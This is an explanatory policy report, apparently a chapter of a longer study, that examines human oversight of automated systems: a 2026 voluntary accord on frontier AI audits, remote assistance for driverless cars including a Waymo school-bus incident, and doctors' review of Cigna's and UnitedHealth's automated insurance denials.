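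Reports differ on what the companies must make public by the end of December. The News International's *Trump administration's latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) says they must publish a process for the controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter, and draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity. Stan, working from the White House statement, says they must announce a roadmap and timeline. Outside experts could look for flaws in a published process, but a timeline would only tell them when the company expects to finish.

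Auditors must be in place by 31 December, a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor who starts promptly may have no finished standard to work from. The accord sets no deadline for completing an assessment, so a single audit could last for years, and it does not require a company to commission another.

### What the auditor audits against

The external auditor has to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House statement as referring to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which suggests that each of the six companies will have its own set of standards. Nothing agreed so far requires these sets to match.

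Suppose two companies each run monitoring software that flags 2,000 suspicious actions by AI agents every day. Company A's standard requires a person to examine every alert within an hour. Company B's standard requires a person to examine 1% of alerts by the next day. The auditors find that A's staff examined 1,900 alerts in time and were late with 100, while B's staff examined the required 20. A's auditor has to report that the control is not operating as intended. B gets a clean report, although nobody looked at 1,980 of its alerts.

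The company with the more demanding standards gets the worse result, so both companies have a reason to write standards they can easily meet. An audit of this kind would not stop this weakening of standards, which is expected under the lemons argument, and could make matters worse by giving company B a certificate to show its customers.

Such an audit can still expose a control that has failed, such as a system that is not isolated as intended, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that a leading company can have such a failure. But to identify a control that works as designed and still requires too little of the company, the auditor needs a standard that somebody other than the company has written or at least approved. The companies' regular meetings might produce one, though they have set no date for it.

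### The accord and the six questions

The accord covers developers, so the "reviewer" in the six questions is whoever checks the model or the company's controls, not an employee who approves individual decisions.

| Question | What the accord and the deadlines settle | What each company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | An internal team, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | How many people, with what qualifications, and what counts as independent |
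| When? | Monitoring during training and deployment | Whether the checks must be finished before a model's release |
| What share of cases? | Nothing | How many test runs, alerts or agent actions a person examines |
| With what time and information? | The board committee receives reports from the teams and the auditors | How long an auditor gets, and with what access to models, logs and staff |
| With what power? | The internal team and the board committee must ensure that problems are fixed | Whether either can halt a training run or block a release |
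| Who checks the reviewer, and who publishes the findings? | The auditor assesses the controls, and the board committee oversees the process | Whether anyone outside the company sees the findings |

The accord is fairly clear about who reviews and who checks the reviewers, which improves on a bare promise that "humans oversee our models". It is weakest on review coverage, where the companies did not commit to any number, so a company could meet all four commitments with three safety staff or three hundred.

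The accord has no provision on publishing the audits, which is a step back from the 2023 commitments. Those included public reports on the capabilities and limitations of significant new models, and the reports supplied much of the material for scoring the companies. If the companies don't publish the audits, nobody could repeat that scoring for the 2026 accord.

### A start or a substitute

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord is "a start" and not the only thing the companies will ever do. The signatories accept in the text that it may make sense over time "to codify these steps into laws and regulations". Shri Narayanan, a professor of engineering at the University of Southern California, thinks the accord balances room for innovation with regulation, and notes that companies also need to innovate in safety. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono,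 2026), written for the Cato Institute, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

There is a reasonable case for starting this way, because nobody has much experience of auditing frontier models and a law written in September 2026 might have fixed the wrong tests. Six companies trying different controls could learn which ones work, and legislators could then copy the best. There are also signs that companies will act without a law. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). That fits the prediction that companies tighten oversight after a public failure, although OpenAI was also under heavy political pressure at the time.

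Critics doubt that the companies' interests will make them do enough. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, objects to placing so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents, and expects the consequences of such incidents to grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks, because the public bears the harm from the companies' unsafe decisions. Even Amodei, who signed, said that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". Another critic, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, has a commercial interest because the firm sells such audits.

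NPR also reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. For those steps, the accord changes little unless it makes the companies carry them out better, and outsiders could not tell whether it has without published results.

The history of the 2023 commitments weakens the claim that the 2026 accord is a start. Those commitments were also supposed to cover the period until regulation, but three years later they have been followed by another voluntary agreement. Trump still opposes federal legislation, and bills that would make outside evaluation compulsory have not become law. The 2026 accord does set dates and require an outsider to examine the controls themselves, so it could provide useful evidence. For outsiders to see that evidence, the companies would have to publish their minimum standards after 31 January, along with the auditors'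 findings. Readers could then see whether Google and SpaceX require the same of the people who monitor their models, and legislators would have six standards to choose from when drafting a law.

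## Remote human assistance for driverless cars

The White House accord lets each AI developer describe the work of its human staff in its own words. Companies that run driverless cars have agreed on terms for what their staff do, but not on how well they must do it. When a car's software cannot interpret something, the car can contact a person in an office that may be thousands of miles away. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how they use these remote staff. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with a letter from Aurora, a developer of driverless trucks (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

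### The car asks, a person advises, the car decides

In its reply, Motional, whose remote staff work in Las Vegas, describes a typical case in which one of its cars reaches a pickup area with unusual traffic controls.

1. The software recognises that it is unsure, stops the car and sends a request with a proposed plan.
2. An agent looks through the car's outside cameras and approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked area.
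3. The software checks the surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it is safe at that moment. If something is in the way, the car stays put, whatever the agent suggested.

When a car run by Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, sends a request to a remote agent, it often keeps driving while it waits for an answer. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Each goes to any free agent with the right training, who usually handles it in seconds and then returns to a shared pool. According to Waymo, the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.

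This resembles the lender that refers doubtful applications to a person, but the lender's reviewer decides the case, while a remote assistant only advises. Waymo's assistants also do not watch the cars for mistakes, so they barely fit the definition of human oversight as monitoring and stepping in. They receive a request only when the software detects uncertainty, so they are not alerted to errors it makes with high confidence.

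### Advice and remote driving

The shared vocabulary comes from J3016, a standard published by the engineering standards body SAE International. Its central term is the "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and planning manoeuvres in real time, but not choosing the destination. A remote driver performs some or all of that task from outside the driver's seat. A remote assistant gives information or advice to a vehicle that is driving itself. The *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains that the department aligned its own definitions with J3016.

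These definitions let an outsider ask a company whether anyone in the office can steer or brake the car, which the statement "a human is in the loop" does not answer. In 2023 an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, added a best practice for remote assistance, with guidance on training and on responding to requests. Two years later the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo against it. The auditors spent several days at a remote centre and checked, among other things, that staff were assisting the cars and not driving them. Waymo believes it was the first company to undergo such an audit. Unlike the auditors under the White House accord, TÜV SÜD had a common text to use, though companies in the industry had helped write it.

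J3016 defines the two roles but does not specify how quickly an assistant must answer, who may do the job, how many cars one person may serve or what the company must disclose. Companies also use the terms loosely. Tesla calls its staff "remote assistance operators", but in rare cases they can take over the controls, which makes them remote drivers while they do. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, off a fast road and onto the shoulder. Waymo does not count this as remote driving and says nobody has used the tool outside training.

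### Senator Markey's investigation

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions. They covered matters such as what remote assistants may do, where they work, how long messages take and how companies keep the assistants sober. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of its assistants work overseas. Markey's office published the results of his inquiry on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

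None of the seven companies would disclose how often people intervene. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the raw number of requests was "not material" to judging its software. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies, while Tesla left the question out of its reply. May Mobility argued that companies have no standard way of counting interventions, so the numbers would not be comparable and could mislead. That is a fair reason to distrust a ranking of the companies, but it also strengthens the case for a standard way of counting.

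Some companies offered partial figures. Motional, for example, disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% now. This suggests its software has become better at getting around them, but without totals, the percentages don't show whether its cars need remote help less often.

Waymo's staffing limits how much help its cars can receive. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo gives about 400,000 rides in that time. That is at most 106 seconds of an assistant's attention per ride. If an answer takes 15 seconds, assistants could be giving up to seven answers per ride, or only one every hundred rides. The published figures are consistent with both rates, which would mean very different degrees of autonomy.

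The companies were more open about other matters, partly in follow-up correspondence with Markey's staff:

| Company | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Driving licence | Where assistants work | Power to drive the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Median 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | US or Philippine | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | None, apart from the unused 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Not given | US, held for at least three years | Texas, California | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
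| Zoox | Worst case 333 | US | United States | None |
| May Mobility | 100–140, worst case 500 | US | Michigan | None |
| Nuro | 200 | US | United States | None |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | US, with a few exceptions for disability | Nevada | None |
| Aurora | Not given | US | Texas, Pennsylvania | None |

Markey's office points out that no federal standard limits delay. It also concludes that each company sets its own safety threshold, but the figures do not quite prove this. They mix medians, typical values and worst cases, and they show measured delays rather than the longest delay each company would accept.

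Some of the variation follows risk, which is consistent with the argument for company discretion. Waymo, for example, reserves collisions and other emergencies for a senior team based entirely in the United States. Other differences are harder to explain by risk. Aurora's assistants support heavy trucks and work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked.

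### Why delay matters less for advice

A car travelling at 30 mph covers 1.3 metres in 100 milliseconds, 3.4 metres in 250 and 6.7 metres in 500. A remote driver would face the delay twice, because the video arrives late and the command takes time to travel back. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, the car would move 6.7 metres between a child stepping into the road and the brakes receiving a signal, even if the driver reacted instantly. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

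Delay matters less when the assistant only gives advice, because the car keeps steering and braking itself. Waymo gives the example of a car that received a suggested route, detected a cyclist about to enter that route and waited. The assistant also needs seconds to look at the scene and respond, so the extra tenth of a second for a connection from the Philippines adds little. Waymo's overseas connection is slower than its domestic one, as Markey says, but that alone is weak evidence of danger.

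The delay figure matters most for Tesla, which did not provide one. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph, which reduces the distance covered in 500 milliseconds to 2.2 metres. Tesla also says its software checks the quality of the connection before accepting commands. These limits are sensible, but an outsider cannot judge whether they are strict enough without knowing the delay.

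If the connection fails, most of the companies design their vehicles to pull over or stop safely. Markey's office takes this as a sign that the cars depend on their assistants, while the companies present it as proof that safety does not depend on them. Both have a point, since a car may need help to continue a trip but not to stop. But stopping can also cause problems. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped on the roads because the traffic signals had gone out, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

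### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 casts doubt on this. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

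At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children on a road with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, so Texas law required traffic to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

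The software had worked correctly until a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Markey's office wondered whether the agent lacked a US licence or had received outdated images over a slow connection. The agent was in Michigan, so an overseas licence or connection is an unlikely explanation. The NTSB has yet to determine the cause, and its account does not include what the agent could see or how long the answer took. Without those details, blaming the agent alone would risk making that person a moral crumple zone, because Waymo had chosen the question, the screen and the working conditions.

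The car's ability to reject bad advice probably offered little protection in Austin. Software can compare a suggested path with what the car's sensors detect, and reject it if a cyclist is in the way. In Austin, however, the software requested help interpreting the signals, and the wrong answer removed its reason for waiting. A standard could require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, though this would mean a short wait. J3016 doesn't help with this problem, because the agent was plainly giving advice, which fits its definition of remote assistance.

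Waymo already knew that its cars had a problem with school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had opened an inquiry in October 2025. NHTSA's *Investigation* describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus and then drove around its front, near children who were getting off. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes in the school year before Waymo issued a recall in December. The recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles, but the January incident happened a month later. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another incident on 25 March.

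### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's best defence is its crash record. It told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas.

This is substantial evidence that a company can make driving safer while choosing its own rules for delay, licences and staffing. A standard that slowed the spread of such cars could lead to more deaths if it brought little extra safety. But the comparison comes from Waymo, and it measures the software and the remote assistants together, so it cannot show whether the assistants prevent crashes or whether better assistance would prevent more. It also leaves out dangerous behaviour that happens to end without a crash, as in Austin.

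Companies did not achieve this record entirely under self-regulation either. NHTSA requires them to report crashes, and Waymo and Zoox say they do not ask the agency to keep their crash descriptions confidential. Outsiders can therefore check part of the record, as they could with chemical plants' emissions. No similar federal data exist on remote assistance.

### California's rules for remote staff

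California's new rules for driverless vehicles, adopted on 28 April 2026, treat remote drivers and remote assistants differently. In the California DMV's *Express Terms*, the marked-up text from January, a remote driver needs an individual state permit, a licence held for three years and a nearly clean driving record. The DMV had also proposed permits for assistants but dropped the idea after the industry objected. It reasoned that assistants do not perform the driving task and that permits would be a burden because staff turnover is high. A company therefore has a lot to gain from having its staff classed as assistants, so borderline cases matter more.

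Assistants still need a valid driving licence, though the rule text does not specify a US one. They must pass training and an assessment for each type of request before they handle it, and the company must record which requests each assistant may handle. The company must also explain to the DMV how it assigns requests and decides how many assistants it needs. An assistant must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop and keep it there. This lets the assistant step in, but it only helps if the assistant knows that something is wrong.

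California's rules set no maximum delay for remote advice. A company applying to test without a driver must report its average and maximum delays to the DMV and describe how it tested that its operations can handle them. Tesla and Aurora left these figures out of their replies to Markey, but would have to include them in a California application. In emergencies, the state requires remote staff to answer calls from police or firefighters within 30 seconds.

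The DMV chose this approach deliberately. It says that no single overarching safety standard exists for automated driving, so it asks each company to explain which standards and methods it used. The company then presents its evidence in a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. As Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes, the DMV must approve a testing permit application if it is "sufficient", but the DMV decides what is sufficient. It can bring in outside experts, who must keep trade secrets confidential.

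Companies must also report crashes, miles driven, certain system failures and "immobilisations", in which a car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue. During testing they must report hard braking as well. They do not have to report how often assistants give advice. An immobilisation counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely, so a company does not have to report one if an assistant's suggestion gets the car moving again. The state also dropped its older requirement to report "disengagements", when automated driving was switched off during testing. The DMV agreed with the industry that routine and precautionary cases made these reports a poor measure of safety.

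California's DMV could previously do little besides suspend or revoke a company's permit. It can now limit a company's fleet size, locations or speeds, or stop its cars from driving in certain weather, according to the agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies still design their own remote assistance, but a regulator sees how it works and can penalize the company for bad results. This is close to the arrangement that worked for nuclear operators.

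Federal rules on remote staff are much more limited. Zoox's NHTSA exemption expressly permits remote guidance and requires training and reporting, but these requirements apply only to Zoox. Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the whole industry, while accepting that remote assistants are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. The senator also promised a bill that would set reporting requirements and standards for assistants' location, qualifications and delay (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

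### The six questions

1. **Who reviews?** Trained employees or contractors do. Motional's training takes about 60 days, and Waymo recertifies its agents every six months. Waymo's Philippine staff work through outside vendors under its supervision.

2. **When?** They usually respond before the car carries out an uncertain manoeuvre, though a Waymo car may settle the matter first. Nobody approves the manoeuvres about which the software has no doubts.

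3. **What share of cases?** The companies keep this secret, and California's reporting list does not cover it.

4. **With what time and information?** Assistants typically have seconds, with live camera images and sometimes the car's own plan. Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time, which could put pressure on them to hurry.

5. **With what power?** Most can only advise. Tesla's can drive slowly as a last resort, and California requires that assistants be able to stop the car.

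6. **Who checks the reviewer, and who publishes the findings?** Companies log the sessions and mostly check them internally. May Mobility records its assistants' screens, and Tesla audits selected sessions every week. TÜV SÜD has audited Waymo, and the DMV can demand information about incidents. The public learned what the agent in Michigan had answered because the NTSB investigated, and the NTSB investigated because the bus belonged to a school district that had reported the cars.

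## Doctors' review of automated health insurance decisions

When a US health insurer refuses on medical grounds to pay for care, a doctor usually has to sign the refusal. This formally puts a human in the loop, with more authority than a remote assistant for a driverless car, who only advises. The central question in lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth, two of the largest insurers, is whether the doctors make the decisions or merely sign those already made by software.

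### How an insurer decides whether to pay

Health insurers generally pay only for care that is "medically necessary", meaning that the patient's condition calls for it. They can check this before treatment (prior authorisation), during a stay in a hospital or nursing facility (continued-stay review), or afterwards, when the bill arrives. The bill lists one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.

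Software can approve routine requests, pick out doubtful ones or predict how much care a patient will need. Automatic approval raises few objections, because the patient gets what the treating doctor ordered. Denials traditionally take more work. Former insurance executives told ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, that a nurse typically screens the claim before a medical director, a doctor employed by the insurer, reviews it. Processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars.

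Many states require the doctor's review because codes leave out most of what matters about a patient. Regulators expect medical directors to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use their expertise. California's regulations call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation", while Maryland's law on employers' group plans requires the insurer's doctors to be objective and flexible. Insurers often promise something similar in their policy documents.

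### 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna's system, PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), reviews bills after treatment. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described it in 2023, using internal records and interviews with former staff:

1. Cigna keeps a list of tests and procedures, with the diagnoses that justify each one.
2. Software compares the two codes on a bill with the list. If they match, Cigna pays.
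3. If they do not match, the software marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director.
4. The medical director signs the denials in batches, without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to do 50.

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 78 doctors for those two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace and about five years of full-time work at five minutes each.

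The savings came from more than doctors' salaries. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had been paying every claim for the test without review, and it estimated that PxDx would turn down over 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A traditional review can cost a few hundred dollars, so reviewing these claims carefully would have lost money. Cigna could realistically either pay them or refuse them cheaply, and it added the test to the list.

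The case of Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, shows what a code can miss. Van Terheyden had persistent bone pain. The treating doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not medically necessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to check for one. An outside reviewer read the file and overruled Cigna seven months after the test.

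As the EDPS points out, the time a review needs depends on the question. A doctor may be able to confirm in 1.2 seconds that two codes do not match, but the software has already checked that. To decide whether this patient needed the test, the doctor has to at least look at the file.

### Cigna's defence

In a public reply, Cigna called the reporting a gross mischaracterisation. It said PxDx is "simple sorting technology" that speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and involves no algorithms, AI or machine learning. Cigna said it pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. It also said that patients have already had the treatment, that doctors in its network should not bill them for what it refuses to pay, and that the treating doctor can correct the code and resubmit the claim. According to Cigna, the savings go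 to the employers and other clients whose plans it runs, and its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

Some of this is persuasive. If Cigna paid 94% of the claims in the two months ProPublica examined, then PxDx handled about five million claims, and most doctors got their money sooner. A published list of codes is also easier to challenge than a statistical model that nobody can inspect.

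The argument over whether PxDx is AI matters less, because a doctor who approves a batch of refusals unread exercises equally little judgement whether a simple list or a neural network produced them. In its answer to a class action, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", though a fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word.

Cigna says medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match, but Alan Muney, the former executive who led the development of the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews them. The records support Muney's account of the speed, though Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, and no court has ruled on which account is right.

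The class action began in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of it proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Under Cigna's policies, a "medical director" would decide medical necessity, but Cigna argued that it had discretion to interpret the plans as allowing PxDx. The judge considered that interpretation an abuse of discretion, according to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to use of automated algorithm in benefit decisions allowed to proceed*. The judge also dismissed three plaintiffs whose claims, according to Cigna, had not gone through PxDx. As Courthouse News explains, a ruling at this stage decides only whether a claim is plausible, not whether it is true.

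### What nH Predict predicts

UnitedHealth's case is harder to judge because its software does not mark anything for denial. The company sells Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages the care of members who move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, for example to recover from a broken leg.

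UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the company's review process. A tool called nH Predict compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long the patient will stay, how much therapy and help they will need, and how far they will recover. It also shows where the similar patients went afterwards. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, follow the patients and can approve further coverage but cannot refuse it. If a coordinator is unsure whether a stay is still necessary, one of about 122 medical directors examines the patient's clinical information and decides. UnitedHealth says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria and do not rely on nH Predict.

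Even on this account, the prediction can affect the outcome. Coordinators use it to help set the date of the next review, though UnitedHealth says they use their own clinical judgement to set the final schedule. Suppose the tool predicts a 17-day stay for one patient and a 30-day stay for another, and the coordinator schedules their reviews accordingly. The first patient then faces a possible refusal almost two weeks before the second, even if the medical director judges both cases independently.

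### Allegations and findings

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. Potter, a longstanding critic of the industry, relies largely on the complaint and press reports. UnitedHealth admits that it did not cover the services Lokken received after the denial, but UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies almost all allegations of wrongdoing.

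The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. According to the complaint, quoted in *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*, employees who depart from its predictions are "disciplined and terminated", even if the patient needs more care. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that internal documents set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to the average over many patients, individual stays could vary more, but shorter stays would have to offset longer ones.

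If the allegation about discipline is true, coordinators had the formal power to approve more care but a strong reason not to use it, like the Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged them from overriding an algorithm. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth Group business that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is a guide for planning care and is not used to make coverage determinations (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

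The court has not decided which side is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The main legal question is therefore whether the company kept its promise about human review.

In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict's purpose, the coordinators' pay and performance reviews, and the work of the company's internal AI Review Board, but not the tool's source code. *Order* (2026) expressly leaves for later whether nH Predict makes coverage determinations. It also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once the company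 began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to look closely, but the software may not have caused it, because a new company with new staff took over the reviews at the same time.

The plaintiffs want compensation for overpaid premiums, among other losses. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that customers would have paid less had they known nH Predict would replace the promised review. This damages claim is a version of the lemons argument, since the customers say they paid for careful human review and could not tell they were getting something cheaper.

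No court has certified the case as a class action, so for now it covers only the named plaintiffs. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and set the trial for December 2027 at the earliest. These dates may slip, because on 1 September the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the rates it files with regulators and told both sides to propose new deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026). Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit, in which arguments over certification run until April 2027 (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

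### What appeals can and cannot show

News stories often report that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". Potter traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 of them (0.2%), and 180 of those appeals (90%) succeed. Nobody has looked again at the other 99,800 denials, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those denials were correct, to 99.98%, if all were wrong.

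Appealed cases are also unlikely to be typical. Patients with strong cases and persistent relatives are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is too high an estimate for all denials. But some of the sickest patients may have good cases and be unable to appeal. An appeal can also succeed because the treating doctor sent new records, and the first decision may then have been reasonable given the information available.

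Even the 0.2% appeal rate may not describe UnitedHealth's patients, because PBS reports the same percentage from federal data on more than 49 million denials by many insurers in 2021. Potter reports that about 12% of prior authorisation denials across Medicare Advantage were appealed in 2023 and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, so appeals reversed about one denial in ten. For Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a congressional committee cited by ProPublica found that about one in five denials were appealed and 80% of those appeals succeeded, so about 16% of denials were reversed. These are substantial minimum rates of reversal, but most denials remain unexamined.

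Low appeal rates also weaken the insurers' defence that patients can always appeal. Cigna expected only 5% of people to challenge a PxDx denial. A better test would be for independent doctors to review a random sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points and would cost little compared with the millions that PxDx saved.

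### What the rules require of the reviewer

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, was an early attempt to define the doctor's role in reviewing automated decisions. It covers the use of an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer gains little by arguing that its software is not AI. Other states followed with laws that are worded differently, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, has its own rules.

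| Rule | Limit on the software | What the human reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 (2025) | May not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed physician or other competent professional must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances |
| Texas SB 815 (2025) | May not make a denial "wholly or partly" | Left to the state's existing rules on medical review |
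| Nebraska LB 77 (2026) | AI may not be the sole basis for a denial | Must have some basis for the denial besides the AI's output |
| Arizona HB 2175 (2026) | No separate limit | The medical director must review each denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |
| CMS guidance for Medicare Advantage (2024) | A predicted length of stay may not by itself justify ending coverage | A physician or other suitable professional must consider the individual patient's circumstances |

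These differences would matter in a case like PxDx. Signing a batch of unopened files would be hard to reconcile with California's list of what the reviewer must consider, or with Arizona's requirement of individual review. Under Nebraska's wording, an insurer could argue that the doctor's signature means the AI was not the sole basis for the denial. Texas's rule against software even "partly" making a denial looks strictest, but it is unclear whether selecting the case and recommending refusal would count.

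None of these rules sets a minimum time per case or requires insurers to publish override rates. A doctor who opened each file for 14 seconds could claim to have considered the patient's history, and a regulator would need the insurer's records to show otherwise. A fixed minimum of five minutes, for example, would be too long for a duplicate bill and too short for a complicated hospital stay, and a doctor with ample time may still follow the software through automation bias. Override rates, together with checks on a random sample, would better show regulators whether the review changes any decisions. Maryland has gone part of the way by requiring insurers to report to the state whether they used AI or other software in making denials.

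The state laws also do not cover many patients. Federal law largely exempts Medicare Advantage plans from state insurance rules, as UnitedHealth's case shows, and it does the same for health plans that large employers fund themselves. SB 1120 would therefore not settle the dispute over nH Predict even if Lokken had lived in California.

In January 2026, CMS began testing a different arrangement in six states. Its pilot, WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), covers selected services in traditional Medicare, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Technology companies use AI to help review whether the services meet Medicare's criteria, and a licensed clinician must make any decision against payment. The companies, which employ the clinicians, receive a share of the savings from care that Medicare does not pay for. This gives them a financial reason to want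 refusals, so independent checks on the clinicians are especially important.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together the state regulators, published a survey of 93 health insurers in 16 states in May 2025. 84% of the insurers said they used AI or machine learning somewhere in their business, and 92% said they had governance principles for it. An insurer can have such principles whether its doctors review a case for five minutes or for 1.2 seconds.

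### The six questions

| Question | PxDx | nH Predict |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Cigna's medical directors | Care coordinators; medical directors for any refusal |
| When? | After treatment, before Cigna refuses payment | During the stay, before coverage ends |
| What share of cases? | Every mismatch, according to Cigna; software pays the other 94% | Every refusal, according to UnitedHealth |
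| With what time and information? | 1.2 seconds on average and no patient file, according to ProPublica | Individual clinical information, according to UnitedHealth; time per case not disclosed |
| With what power? | Formal power to decide; how often doctors overrule the software is unknown | Coordinators can extend coverage, but allegedly risk discipline for departing from the prediction |
| Who checks the reviewer, and who publishes the findings? | Monthly scorecards count the cases each doctor clears; journalists published the figures | An internal AI Review Board oversees the tool; the lawsuit is bringing out some of its documents |

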